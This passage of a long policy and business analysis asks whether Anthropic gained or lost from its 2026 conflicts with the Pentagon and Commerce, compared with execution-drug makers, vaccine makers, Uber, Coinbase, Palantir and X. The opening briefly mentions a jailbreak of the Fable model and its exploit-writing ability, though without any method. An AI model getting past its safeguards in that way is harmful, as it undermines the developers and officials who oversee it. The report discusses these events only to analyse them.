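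Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. When it tested the Amazon findings, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. If those results are right, the order was out of proportion to the flaw. Officials also knew the model already, because the government had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before release. But they had at most three days to judge the new jailbreak, and Anthropic had described the underlying model as exceptionally capable, so a short pause for checking would have been defensible.

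The other explanation is that the February conflict had made Anthropic a target. Hegseth encouraged this reading. Two days after the order, he boasted that his department had kicked Anthropic out "forever" and wrote that every passing day proved him right. His post shows that he was pleased with the order, but not that he had a role in it. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business also complained of a lack of trust, but blamed it on Anthropic's handling of the Fable problem. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been at a wellness retreat that Friday.

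Several facts count against the idea that the order was a vendetta. The warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. A different department issued the order and withdrew it within three weeks. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

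Officials treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before the launch rather than shutting down a product people were already using. But they had asked Anthropic first too. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, and OpenAI had the advantage of seeing what happened next. A company that refused officials in June might have received an order even if it had not refused them in February.

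The safety concern was probably genuine, and the government would probably have wanted some limit on any company's model with these abilities. The earlier quarrel may have made both sides less patient on June 12, but the evidence is circumstantial. Commerce's internal messages from that week could show whether it did. Outsiders can also watch how the department responds when someone finds a similar jailbreak in a rival's public model.

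### Access to officials

Anthropic's access worsened in some places but not others. It lost most of its access to the Pentagon. Amodei also harmed his position with an internal memo accusing OpenAI and the Pentagon of "just straight up lies". The memo reached the press on March 4, and he publicly apologized for its tone.

By June, Amodei had become a difficult person to send to Washington. Tom Brown, another of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick during the talks over Fable, while Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction, according to people quoted by Fortune (2026). Having a chief executive who cannot usefully negotiate with a regulator harms a company, although the harm does not appear in its accounts. Yet the damage was far from total, since Anthropic had spent the previous weeks working with the White House, the Treasury and Commerce on Trump's executive order.

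### An illustrative account

The account below covers the first year after the clash, in millions of dollars. It is meant to show which assumptions matter, and several entries are guesses.

| Item | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government business lost | 150 | 500 | Ramasamy's figures for the Pentagon and for the whole public sector |
| Commercial business lost | 10 | 300 | Low: confirmed cuts only. High: all the FDA revenue, disrupted talks, paused contract and halved contract |
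| Legal expense | 10 | 50 | A guess |
| June shutdown | 0 | 120 | Low: the clash played no part. High: it was the only cause, and Anthropic lost 5% of its revenue for 18 days |
| **Total cost** | **170** | **970** | |
| Consumer subscriptions gained | 10 | 160 | Low: 3 million new users, of whom 5% pay for three months. High: 5 million, of whom 13% pay for a year |
| Business customers gained | 0 | 330 | High: the stand caused 1% of the $33 billion growth from February to May |
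| **Total gain** | **10** | **490** | |

Anthropic lost a net $960 million if its costs were high and its gains low, or gained a net $320 million if its costs were low and its gains high. These amounts are about 2% and 0.7% of its annualized revenue in May. Both estimates count sales as profit, which overstates both the costs and the gains because running the model is expensive.

Consumer subscriptions, the most visible gain, do not cover even the low estimate of the costs, so whether the clash made or lost money depends on business customers. To cover the low estimate, the clash must have caused about 0.5% of the growth from February to May. To cover the high estimate, it must have caused about 3%. Nobody outside the company can detect shares that small, so nobody can tell from public figures whether the company came out ahead. It is much easier to show that the effect was small compared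 with the company's overall growth.

The account also measures how things turned out, but whether Anthropic's refusal was brave or reckless depends on the risk at the time. On February 26, nobody knew that a judge would suspend most of the measures a month later. If the directors had seen a one-in-three chance that the full set of measures would last all year and cost $3 billion, the expected loss would have been $1 billion, more than the high estimate of the clash's actual cost.

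### Google in China and Lavabit

Two older cases show that how much a company loses in a clash depends heavily on what the government can take away. Google opened a censored search engine for China in 2006. In January 2010, after hackers in China broke into its systems and targeted the email accounts of human rights activists, Google announced it would stop censoring results. In March it began sending Chinese users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong.

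Google could afford this. It had about a third of China's search market, but analysts thought the country brought in only a few hundred million dollars a year, out of total revenue of nearly $24 billion. The company's revenue grew by 24% in 2010. The larger cost was the growth it missed later. Revenue at its Chinese rival Baidu rose from about $650 million in 2009 to more than $5 billion in 2013. Google would not have won all of that, since the Chinese government had been obstructing it for years. Still, it regretted the loss enough that by 2018 it was working on another censored search engine, the plan its employees protested.

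Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 410,000 accounts, including one that belonged to Edward Snowden, who had leaked secrets from the National Security Agency. In the summer of 2013, a court ordered its owner, Ladar Levison, to give the FBI the encryption keys that protected every customer's messages. He first gave the FBI a printout of the keys in tiny type. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, and then he closed the service on August 8.

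Levison gained a great deal of admiration, and supporters gave more than $200,000 to help him develop new email software. But Lavabit did not reopen until 2017, so it had nothing to sell when its reputation for protecting customers was at its best.

The US government was hardly a customer of Lavabit's, so Lavabit would not have seen the danger by looking at the government's share of its revenue. The danger came from the government's legal power over the whole service. China's government, by contrast, could shut Google out of one market but had no power over its business elsewhere.

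Anthropic is in both positions. As a customer, the US government mattered even less to it than China did to Google. As a regulator, the same government switched off its best models worldwide with one letter. Kessler told the House committee in July that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A director weighing a clash therefore needs to know both the share of sales the government buys and the share it could stop. The government buys less than 1% of what Anthropic sells, but it could stop all sales of any new model powerful enough to alarm Commerce.

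## What drug makers gained by refusing governments

The closest precedent for Anthropic's red lines comes from the drug industry. Many American prisons execute people with ordinary hospital drugs, and the companies that make those drugs refuse to supply them for executions. Like Anthropic, these companies sell a lawful product and try to stop a government from using it in a way the law allows. But their customers are hospitals and wholesalers, which don't quickly switch suppliers out of admiration for a chief executive. Their experience therefore shows whether defying a government can benefit a company that has no consumer app.

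### How execution drugs became scarce

For years, prisons executed people with three drugs given in turn: an anesthetic, a paralytic that stops breathing, and potassium chloride, which stops the heart. Drug makers' early objections went largely unnoticed. In 2001, Abbott Laboratories wrote to state prison departments asking them not to use its anesthetic. But drug makers controlled distribution so loosely that states could still buy what they needed, according to *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026).

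Hospira, the only American maker of the anesthetic sodium thiopental, had production problems at home and planned to make the drug near Milan. The Italian government demanded an assurance that none of it would be used in executions. Hospira could not control who bought its products, so it stopped making the drug in January 2011. Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* quotes Hospira as saying it could not "take the risk that we will be held liable" by the Italian authorities. American prisons lost their supply because Hospira was complying with the Italian government.

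Other European governments took similar steps. Britain banned exports of thiopental to the United States. Stafford reported that Germany's drug industry agreed to the health minister's request not to supply the drug for executions. In December 2011, the European Union imposed export controls on execution drugs generally.

States switched to another anesthetic, pentobarbital, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold under the name Nembutal. Doctors also use it for severe epilepsy, so Lundbeck could not withdraw it without harming patients. *Damned if you do, Damned if you don’t?* (2012) analyzes this as a conflict between two human rights responsibilities, avoiding complicity in executions and not depriving patients of a medicine. Lundbeck said at first that only withdrawing the drug would keep it out of executions.

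In July 2011, Lundbeck decided to supply pentobarbital through a single controlled program, review every order, and reject those from prisons in states that were carrying out executions. Distributors had to sign an agreement not to make the drug available for executions (Gabbatt and Batty, *Danish firm Lundbeck to stop US jails using drug for lethal injections*, 2011). Lundbeck admitted that it "can't make guarantees" because it had never sold to prisons directly (Death Penalty Information Center, *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*, 2025). That December, it sold the drug to another company and said that pentobarbital had never been an important part of its business.

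Other manufacturers adopted similar controls over the next five years, and Pfizer was the last major one to do so. It had acquired several execution drugs when it bought Hospira in 2015 for about $15 billion. In its earlier policy, Pfizer conceded that prisons might still obtain its products, according to The Day's *Pfizer says it is tightening restrictions on its drugs*. In May 2016 it announced stricter rules, under which it would sell seven products only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, on condition that they did not resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that they wanted the drugs only for patients, and Pfizer promised to monitor sales and act on violations. *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reports that all 25 companies with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had by then declared their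 opposition to the drugs' use in executions. The Associated Press expected little immediate effect, presumably because Hospira had already banned this use of its drugs.

### What a contract can enforce

These contracts mainly bind distributors. A wholesaler that knowingly resells a drug for an execution breaks its agreement and risks losing access to the manufacturer's other products, which are worth far more than one prison's order. The prison may not have signed any contract. If it obtains the drug through deception or a wholesaler's mistake, the drug will still work in an execution, and the manufacturer can only demand it back, go to court or refuse future sales.

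A threat to stop selling to a state can be powerful because states also buy medicines for patients. Drug makers warned Ohio they would stop selling to the state if it diverted their products to executions, according to KFF Health News' *States Try to Obscure Execution Details as Drugmakers Hinder Lethal Injection*. The governor halted executions there in 2020.

Courts have been less dependable. In 2017, Arkansas was hurrying to execute several men before its drugs expired. McKesson, a large distributor, sued over a paralytic it had sold to the state. It said that prison officials had ordered the drug under a doctor's medical license and had it delivered to a health facility so that the purchase looked medical. Two trial judges blocked the drug's use, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overruled both, and the state executed four men in eight days.

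Alvogen did better in Nevada the next year. The state planned to use the company's sedative, midazolam, to execute Scott Dozier on July 11, 2018. Alvogen sued the day before, and a judge stopped the execution. Common Dreams (2018) reported that a lawyer for Nevada called the suit "just PR damage control".

In September, the court found that Nevada had obtained the drug by "subterfuge". It also found that Alvogen faced harm that could not be repaired later, including damage to its reputation, lost sales and the possible loss of investors. The state's lawyer may have been right that Alvogen was protecting its image, but the finding means the company had a financial interest in doing so. However, the finding came early in the case and was partly a prediction. Dozier later killed himself, and the Nevada Supreme Court dismissed the dispute as moot in 2019, so the case set no precedent for other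 drug makers.

### How states got the drugs anyway

States responded by hiding their suppliers. Every state that has carried out an execution since 2010 has adopted secrecy laws or policies, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Many states also turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order under looser regulation than manufacturers face. One in San Antonio prepared pentobarbital for Texas. Michigan Public's *Unmarked cars and secret orders* (2024) reports that inspectors found lapses in sterile practice there, including a technician's leaving the preparation room and returning without changing gowns.

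Idaho officials flew on private planes with thousands of dollars in cash to buy execution drugs from pharmacies in other states, and an Oklahoma official admitted to calling pharmacies in India. Idaho also authorized execution by firing squad, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas for executions.

Secret purchases are expensive. Between October 2024 and the fall of 2025, Texas spent more than $775,000 on pentobarbital. If that money bought the eight executions' worth listed in its records, the drug cost about $97,000 per execution. Indiana spent $600,000 on two doses that expired before it could use them. Some of the Texas vials had manufacturer-style expiration dates, so some of the drug apparently still gets past companies' controls. Hikma, one of two companies that make the drug in the United States, told NBC News that it had written to states every year for eight years to repeat its objections.

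The refusals probably reduced executions, but it is uncertain by how much. The annual number fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but over the same period courts also imposed fewer death sentences and blocked some executions for other reasons. In 2025 the total was above 40 again, the highest in more than a decade. A South Carolina senator who wanted to keep suppliers' names secret complained in 2023 that the state could not carry out its own law "because of some corporate policy". The Pentagon complained similarly that Anthropic held "an operational veto".

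The conflict continued in 2026, when the Justice Department again authorized pentobarbital for federal executions. The Biden administration had stopped its use over concerns about unnecessary pain. On September 30, Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike, but she was still alive after two doses, according to ABC News' *The drug used in Tennessee's failed execution has come under past scrutiny* (2026). ABC News' *State seeks to block Christa Pike's attorneys from inspecting execution drug* (2026) reports that the state is now trying to stop her lawyers from inspecting the drug because that would reveal the supplier. In November, Indiana executed Jeffrey Weisheit, although his lawyers and some legislators had asked for a delay over concerns about the state's supplier.

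Secrecy also makes refusing less likely to improve a company's reputation. If nobody can find out whose drug a prison used, a company that carefully enforces its controls looks the same as one that doesn't. Legislators could instead require companies to refuse. Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1564* (2026), introduced in February, would prohibit companies that do business in the state from knowingly supplying drugs for executions.

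### Who rewarded the drug makers?

Investors provide the best evidence, but it mostly concerns losses that companies avoided. In May 2011, the Danish pension fund Unipension sold all its Lundbeck shares, partly because of the company's handling of the misuse of pentobarbital. After Lundbeck introduced its controls, a manager at ATP, a much larger Danish fund, said they would be "great for Lundbeck" if they worked, according to IPE, a magazine about pension investing. IPE also reported that a Danish doctors' fund, which had sold €6.4 million of Hospira shares in 2013, reconsidered after Hospira agreed to keep potassium chloride away from American prisons.

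Mylan lost more investors before it acted. The German firm DJE Kapital sold $70 million of Mylan shares in 2014 because the company would not guarantee that its paralytic would not be used in executions. DJE's managing director told NBC News that clients would object if they learned the firm owned shares in such a supplier. The Dutch pension fund ABP sold its remaining €9 million stake after learning that a Virginia prison had the drug, according to Fierce Pharma's *Dutch pension fund pulls out of Mylan amid death penalty drug concerns*. In September 2015, after six months of talks in The Hague that included major investors, Mylan said it would contractually bar its distributors from selling the drug for executions.

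These sums were small for the companies. Mylan was worth close to $20 billion in 2014, so DJE's stake was about 0.4% of the company. Lundbeck said that investors outside Denmark had shown almost no interest in the issue. The doctors' fund considered buying back its shares, but none of these reports describes an investor who bought shares because a company had refused.

Even a small loss could matter, though, because sales for executions were even smaller. If each execution used $1,000 worth of a company's drugs, 50 executions a year would bring in $50,000. Companies probably spent more on setting up and monitoring the controls than they lost in sales.

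Companies also gained a more practical benefit from keeping their drugs out of executions. They avoided legal trouble with European governments and protected their trade with American hospitals, which was a much larger business than selling to prisons. In 2013, Missouri planned an execution with propofol, a common anesthetic that the United States imported mainly from Europe. The governor called it off because of fears that the European Union would restrict exports of the drug.

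There is little evidence that the public rewarded drug makers for refusing. The UN human rights chief praised Pfizer's decision, according to UN News' *UN human rights chief welcomes Pfizer's decision*, but patients seldom know who made the sedative a hospital gives them. Robert Dunham, then head of the Death Penalty Information Center, argued in comments published by Prison Legal News that using a life-saving drug to kill damages its brand and is "bad for business." His argument gives companies a reason to avoid being linked to executions, but it does not imply that refusing wins customers. About 60% of Americans supported the death penalty in 2016, so Pfizer could have offended many people, but it faced no noticeable boycott.

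Refusing to supply drugs for executions did not visibly improve the drug makers' reputations from what they were before 2010, when almost nobody asked where prisons bought their drugs. But it kept them from becoming known as execution suppliers, which would have lost them some investors and caused them trouble in Europe.

### The September 2020 vaccine pledge

In the summer of 2020, President Trump repeatedly suggested that a COVID-19 vaccine might be ready before the November election. Many people feared that political pressure would lead the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and vaccines, to authorize one too early. On September 8, nine chief executives published a joint pledge. They led AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi.

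The full text, which Pfizer published, contains four promises. The most important was that the companies would seek approval or emergency authorization only after showing that a vaccine was safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial (a large test in people) designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. They also promised to put the safety of vaccinated people first, maintain high scientific and ethical standards, and work to supply enough vaccines, including for other countries.

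The companies were already expected to do most of this. They called their promises "consistent with existing standards and practices" and noted that the FDA required large, randomized trials. But the FDA had left some room for earlier applications. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had said that if a company applied before the end of Phase 3, "we may find that appropriate" (Fort Worth Star-Telegram, 2020). The companies were promising not to apply early without convincing Phase 3 results.

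The companies' pledge did not require them to wait until their trials had finished, so Pfizer did not break it by applying for emergency authorization on November 20 while still monitoring its volunteers. In October, the FDA had asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. That rule probably did more than the pledge to prevent a vaccine from being authorized before the election.

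The signers also lost little by making the pledge. It did not mention Trump, and the leading American and European developers all accepted the same limit, so none had to fear that another signer would get ahead by applying early. KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that called the pledge an unusual joint move among rivals. The signers would have lost more if the president had publicly demanded an application before the results were ready.

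### Did the pledge improve trust?

Polls show no immediate benefit. The share of Americans who told Gallup they would take a free, FDA-approved COVID-19 vaccine fell from 61% in late August, before the pledge, to 50% in late September. It then rose to 58% around the end of October and 63% in late November. Separate Pew Research Center polls found 51% willing in September and 60% in November.

The recovery began before Pfizer announced on November 9 that its vaccine worked, so successful trials cannot explain the early part. The pledge may have helped, as may the FDA's stricter rule and the growing likelihood that no vaccine would arrive before the election. National polls cannot separate these explanations, but researchers could have tested the pledge's effect by telling a random half of respondents about it and comparing the two groups' answers.

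The industry's reputation improved much more than confidence in the vaccine did. In Harris polls, the share of Americans with a positive view of drug companies rose from 32% in January 2020 to 62% in February 2021. Pfizer climbed from 61st to 7th in Harris's 2021 ranking of prominent companies, and Moderna entered it in 3rd place. But all nine companies signed the pledge on the same day, so it cannot explain gains that Pfizer and Moderna made and the other signers did not. Pfizer and Moderna stood out because their vaccines came first and worked very well, while Merck abandoned its candidates and Sanofi's was delayed.

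The improvement also began before the pledge and did not last. In Gallup's annual survey of industries, positive ratings of drug companies had already risen from 27% in 2019 to 34% in August 2020. By 2023, they had fallen to 18%.

### Vaccine makers and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

Vaccine makers faced a more direct conflict in 2025 but avoided it for most of the year. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, became health secretary in February. He replaced the government's independent vaccine advisers with people who shared his views, dropped broad recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines, and later cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children. Kennedy says the changes make vaccines safer and bring US policy closer to that of similar countries.

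These policies hurt sales. GSK, Pfizer, Sanofi and Merck all reported declines in their vaccine businesses for the third quarter of 2025, according to BioSpace's *Pesky ‘Macro Factors’—aka RFK Jr.—Come for Vaccine Pharmas’ Wallets*. In the first quarter of 2026, Pfizer's worldwide COVID-19 vaccine sales fell 59% from a year earlier, PharmaVoice reported, partly because the US had narrowed its recommendation. Vaxcyte, a smaller company, postponed human trials of a strep throat vaccine to save cash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Can we talk about RFK Jr.?’* (2025).

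Even so, criticism from executives was unusual enough to make news in early 2026. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, told reporters that the changes had "zero scientific merit" and served a political agenda. Paul Hudson, then head of Sanofi, complained about misinformation. *Vaccine makers feel a chill*, a Reuters report published by KSL, called these "rare public rebukes".

Executives had good reasons for caution. Kennedy's department approves vaccines, recommends them and influences how easily people can sue manufacturers. A federal fund compensates people injured by vaccines, which protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. The head of one biotechnology company said losing the fund would affect decisions about whether to proceed with a vaccine, according to KFF Health News' *Kennedy’s Anti-Vaccine Strategy Risks Forcing Shots Off Market, Manufacturers Warn*. Federal advisers could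 also recommend against aluminum, an ingredient in many vaccines, which could force companies to reformulate them at great expense.

The largest companies also had other business with the administration. They earn most of their money from drugs other than vaccines, and in 2025 they were worried about tariffs and pressure to cut prices. That September, Pfizer agreed with Trump to lower some prices in return for three years of tariff relief. A public fight over vaccines could have endangered such deals.

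Criticizing Kennedy would also have brought in few customers. A parent who admires Bourla cannot easily reward Pfizer, because doctors and insurers largely decide which vaccines to offer, and official recommendations influence both. Medical societies were already fighting the policies in court. CIDRAP reported that the American Academy of Pediatrics argued its case before a judge in February 2026. If the societies win, manufacturers will benefit without having opposed the government.

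Moderna did benefit from a public dispute with the FDA. In February 2026, the agency refused to review the company's application for a new flu vaccine. Moderna publicized the refusal, and the agency reversed its decision within days. Healthbeat's *Anti-vaccine polices may be slowing, but the damage could be lasting* (2026) says that many people attributed the reversal to White House pressure. Moderna had also offered a compromise on how the FDA would assess the vaccine for older people, so publicity may not have been the only cause. The timing also helped, because the White House was worried about the midterm elections. Axios' *Trump-MAHA split complicates midterm agenda* (2026) describes the White House as weighing Kennedy's supporters against persuadable voters. A company may therefore gain from publicity when one part of a government has reason to overrule another.

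### How the drug cases compare with AI

The drug makers' willingness to resist seems to have depended heavily on whom they were resisting. State prisons bought few drugs and could not license or ban them, while Kennedy's department could damage a company's whole vaccine business. The table compares the two public stands with Anthropic's.

| | Execution drugs | 2020 vaccine pledge | Anthropic in 2026 |
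|---|---|---|---|
| Government's power over the company | Small for state prisons | Large, but Trump needed the vaccines | Large, as a customer and a regulator |
| Control after sale | Can refuse new orders but cannot disable a vial | Not needed, since companies limited their own applications | Cannot disable an installed model but can train limits into it |
| Competitors | All 25 approved makers refused by 2016 | Nine leading developers signed together | OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal within hours |
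| Official support | European governments and export rules | Published FDA standards | Some judges, but no regulator |

AI and drugs differ in two ways once a product has left the company. First, no drug maker can produce a sedative that works in surgery but fails in an execution, whereas Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain tasks before delivering it. Such a limit is harder for a buyer to evade than a distribution contract, but it gives the buyer more reason to worry about reliability. Second, a model doesn't expire as pentobarbital does, but it soon becomes outdated. A military that wants the latest version has to return to the supplier, so the company keeps some influence even if it cannot switch off its old models.

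Governments also replace drug suppliers and AI suppliers differently. Pentobarbital is simple enough for a local pharmacy to prepare, so states could obtain it without the drug makers. No small contractor could make a substitute for Claude, but the Pentagon only needed one capable rival to accept its terms. If every leading AI company had refused, the department would have had far more trouble finding a replacement than Texas had.

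Companies that refuse a government together are better protected, but each has less to gain. Pfizer could not win hospitals from competitors by refusing to supply drugs for executions, because its competitors refused too, but a state also could not easily single it out for punishment. Anthropic attracted some of OpenAI's users because OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, which also meant the Pentagon could do without Anthropic and blacklist it. A director who wants new customers might prefer that the company refuse alone, while one who mainly wants its limit on government use to last should want competitors to adopt the same limit.

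An independent regulator can make a refusal easier to defend. In 2020, vaccine makers could point to FDA standards that they had not written, and anyone who wanted the companies to seek authorization earlier had to argue with the government's own scientists. By 2025, Kennedy oversaw the FDA, and the companies lost much of that protection. Anthropic argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but it had no independent regulator's standard to cite, so officials could treat its technical judgment as one supplier's opinion.

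## Companies that gained by fighting regulators or suing the military

Anthropic and the makers of execution drugs fought to keep limits on how governments used their products. Many companies that clash with governments instead want to escape a limit that officials have set, or to sell a government more than it plans to buy. Some of them have won admirers too, so an improved reputation is not in itself evidence that a company protected anyone.

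A company that defeats a rule benefits from the defeat even if nobody thinks better of the company. Any estimate of how much it gained from a better reputation also has to exclude that benefit.

### Uber and New York's cap on cars

In the summer of 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio and his City Council allies backed a bill that would have limited Uber's growth in the city to 1% during a yearlong study of the company's effects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015). Uber said this meant 201 more cars in a year, fewer than were joining in a week, Quartz reported.

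Uber hired the political consultant Bradley Tusk, who had only weeks to mobilize riders and drivers, according to Kellogg School of Management's *Tusk Strategies' Campaign for Uber in New York City* (2016). The company added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed riders a map with almost no cars. It also ran television ads, mailed leaflets attacking politicians who backed the cap, and called voters in important council districts. According to WNYC's *To Fight City Hall, Uber Plays to Race*, the main message was that the cap would hurt nonwhite riders and drivers. The ads also pointed out that the yellow taxi industry was among de Blasio's largest donors.

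Both arguments had some merit. Yellow taxis had long neglected neighborhoods outside Manhattan, and established businesses often use regulation to keep out competitors. Uber's claim that the cap would eliminate 10,000 jobs was weaker. If 201 cars were joining every week, about 10,450 would have joined in a year, so the company may have counted each of those cars as a lost job. But some of the drivers would have worked part time or found other work.

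The day before the council was due to vote, the city dropped the cap in return for Uber's agreement to a four-month study. Uber had won over its own riders, and through them the politicians who needed their votes. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed*, call this influence platform power. Politicians defer to such a company mainly because large numbers of consumers rely on it for access to goods and services, rather than because of its lobbying. In an interview with Good Authority, Thelen described how these companies mobilize their users politically. Uber mobilized the users it already had, whereas Anthropic, which fewer than half of registered voters had heard of in 2026, gained new users from its dispute.

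The best evidence that Uber gained is the growth in New York's for-hire vehicles, from 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 three years later, over 80,000 of them working with ride-hailing apps. But this growth came from defeating the cap, and it might have happened even if the public liked Uber no better.

The evidence on reputation mostly concerns the mayor. In May 2015, 44% of voters approved of de Blasio's performance and 40% did not. His ratings had slipped by early August, and Fortune (2015) cites an aide who attributed much of the decline to Uber's campaign. The aide had an obvious reason to blame an advertising campaign rather than the mayor's policies, and a decline in the mayor's ratings doesn't show that Uber's reputation improved.

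The campaign was cheap for a company valued at $50 billion. Uber had spent a little over $200,000 on lobbyists in the previous 18 months, though television advertising would have cost extra. The campaign hurt Uber more later, when it needed the same politicians again. In August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new for-hire licenses for a year. WRAL's *3 Years Ago, Uber Beat Back a Cap on Vehicles* attributes the change partly to Uber's conduct, including complaints about discrimination and a 2017 campaign to delete the app. At least six taxi drivers had also killed themselves in the months before the vote, and friends and relatives blamed the difficulty of earning a living. Governor Andrew Cuomo, who had spoken against the first cap, did not oppose the second. The council speaker, Corey Johnson, had also opposed the first cap and told a rally that he had been wrong.

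Uber's political standing lasted three years at most, but the second cap did not remove any cars from the road, so Uber kept the fleet it had built while it was popular. Brief public support can be very valuable if a company uses it to make changes that are hard to undo.

### Coinbase and the Securities and Exchange Commission

Coinbase is the most prominent American cryptocurrency exchange. On June 6, 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, sued it for operating as an unregistered securities exchange, broker and clearing agency. The case depended on whether the tokens traded on Coinbase were securities, which are investments, such as shares, whose sellers must give the public detailed disclosures. Coinbase said they were not, and also argued that the SEC had never written workable rules for cryptocurrency and was making policy through lawsuits.

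The second argument was fairly strong. The SEC had let Coinbase sell shares to the public in 2021, when its business was much the same, and Coinbase had formally asked the agency for new rules in 2022. But the company did not win in court. In March 2024 a judge dismissed a small part of the case and let the rest go ahead. In January 2025 she allowed Coinbase to appeal early, according to the timeline in Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift*.

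Coinbase was more successful in politics. It launched a campaign group for cryptocurrency owners and gave tens of millions of dollars to Fairshake, a political fund that spent heavily on the 2024 elections. Donald Trump promised during the campaign to end the crackdown on the industry, and the day after he took office, the SEC announced a task force to write a clearer framework for crypto. On February 27, 2025, the SEC said it was dropping its case against Coinbase because of the task force's pending work (SEC, 2025). Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, called the decision "righting a major wrong" (Weiss and Schwartz, 2025), though the SEC had not conceded that the case was wrong.

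Coinbase courted cryptocurrency owners, investors and politicians. Its shares roughly quadrupled between the day before the suit and the end of 2024, but most of that increase would probably have happened without the clash. The price of bitcoin more than tripled over the same period, and Coinbase earns more when prices rise and people trade.

The dismissal itself was valuable to Coinbase, because losing could have forced it to stop much of its American business. But the SEC soon dropped similar cases against two other exchanges, Kraken and Binance, so a company did not have to lead the fight to benefit. Coinbase may have helped bring about the political change that ended all three cases, and if so, its spending also benefited its competitors.

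Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said the legal fees were about $50 million, less than 1% of the company's 2024 revenue. Coinbase risked much more than the fees, because if the election had gone the other way, it would have faced the same lawsuit under officials it had campaigned against.

### Palantir and the Army

Palantir, which sells software that combines and analyzes large amounts of data, sued the Army in 2016 for refusing to consider buying that software. The Army was seeking one contractor to design and build the next version of its main system for processing intelligence from many kinds of sensors. Palantir already had a product to sell, and it argued that the Army's solicitation shut the company out.

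The company first complained to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts, and lost. Arnold & Porter (2018) summarizes the Army's reasons, which were ordinary for a buyer of complicated equipment. Officials had found that no commercial product met every requirement, and they wanted one contractor to bear the risk of making all the parts work together.

Palantir then relied on a 1994 law that requires agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". The law firm blog Inside Government Contracts (2018) calls the provision largely overlooked. The Court of Federal Claims agreed that the Army had failed to determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs, and ordered the Army to stop the purchase until it did. An appeals court upheld that order in September 2018, according to Justia's *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*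 (2018), but neither court told the Army to choose Palantir.

Palantir's case also had a national defense argument. Some units in Afghanistan had asked for its software while the Army was spending heavily to develop its own. If a better tool was already for sale, waiting for the Army's version could have endangered soldiers as well as wasted money.

In 2019 the Army chose Palantir over Raytheon for a contract worth up to about $800 million to supply part of the same intelligence system. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement with Palantir that could be worth $10 billion over ten years. The lawsuit probably helped Palantir win the first contract, because it made the Army consider commercial software. It contributed much less to the second, which came after nine years of changes in the product, the government and the demand for AI.

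The Army was willing to buy from Palantir after the company sued it, in sharp contrast to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. One reason is that contractors often challenge purchasing decisions in court, so officials are used to it. Palantir also wanted to do more for the military, and even an official who resented the lawsuit had no reason to fear that the company's software would refuse an order.

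Palantir has since made service to the military part of its appeal to recruits. It worked on Project Maven after Google withdrew, and its leaders criticized technology companies that refused such work. When Palantir listed its shares in 2020, its chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors that the company had less and less in common with Silicon Valley's values. In 2025 it advertised on university campuses with warnings about the future of the West. Anduril, a weapons maker whose founders include former Palantir employees, recruits similarly.

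This is ideological recruiting, in which a company looks for people who want the job partly for its political purpose. Anthropic recruits people who worry about AI in the same way. This may save an employer trouble later, since the freelancers in Burbano's study worked less hard when they disagreed with a company's politics. It also has the weakness that Jacob Coxon's resignation exposed at Anthropic. In May 2025, 13 former Palantir employees published a letter accusing the company of betraying its founding principles through its work for the Trump administration.

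The lawsuit gave Palantir a good story to tell recruits about fighting a bureaucracy on behalf of soldiers. The number who joined because of it is unknown. The best clue would be the change in Palantir's offer acceptance rate after the first ruling, in October 2016.

### X and Brazil's Supreme Court

Elon Musk's conflict with Brazil went worse for his company. In 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, ordered Musk's social network X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. Many of the accounts belonged to supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, which left it without a legal representative in the country. Moraes suspended the service nationwide on August 30.

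Musk called this censorship, and the complaint had some basis. Moraes had kept many of his orders secret, and the same judge was investigating the accounts, ordering their removal and punishing X for disobeying. The ban also cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong. But a panel of five justices unanimously upheld it.

*Brazil lifts ban on Elon Musk's X after platform complies* (Sahmkow, 2024) includes a photograph of some Bolsonaro supporters with a sign thanking Musk at a rally in São Paulo on September 7, when they could not legally use X.

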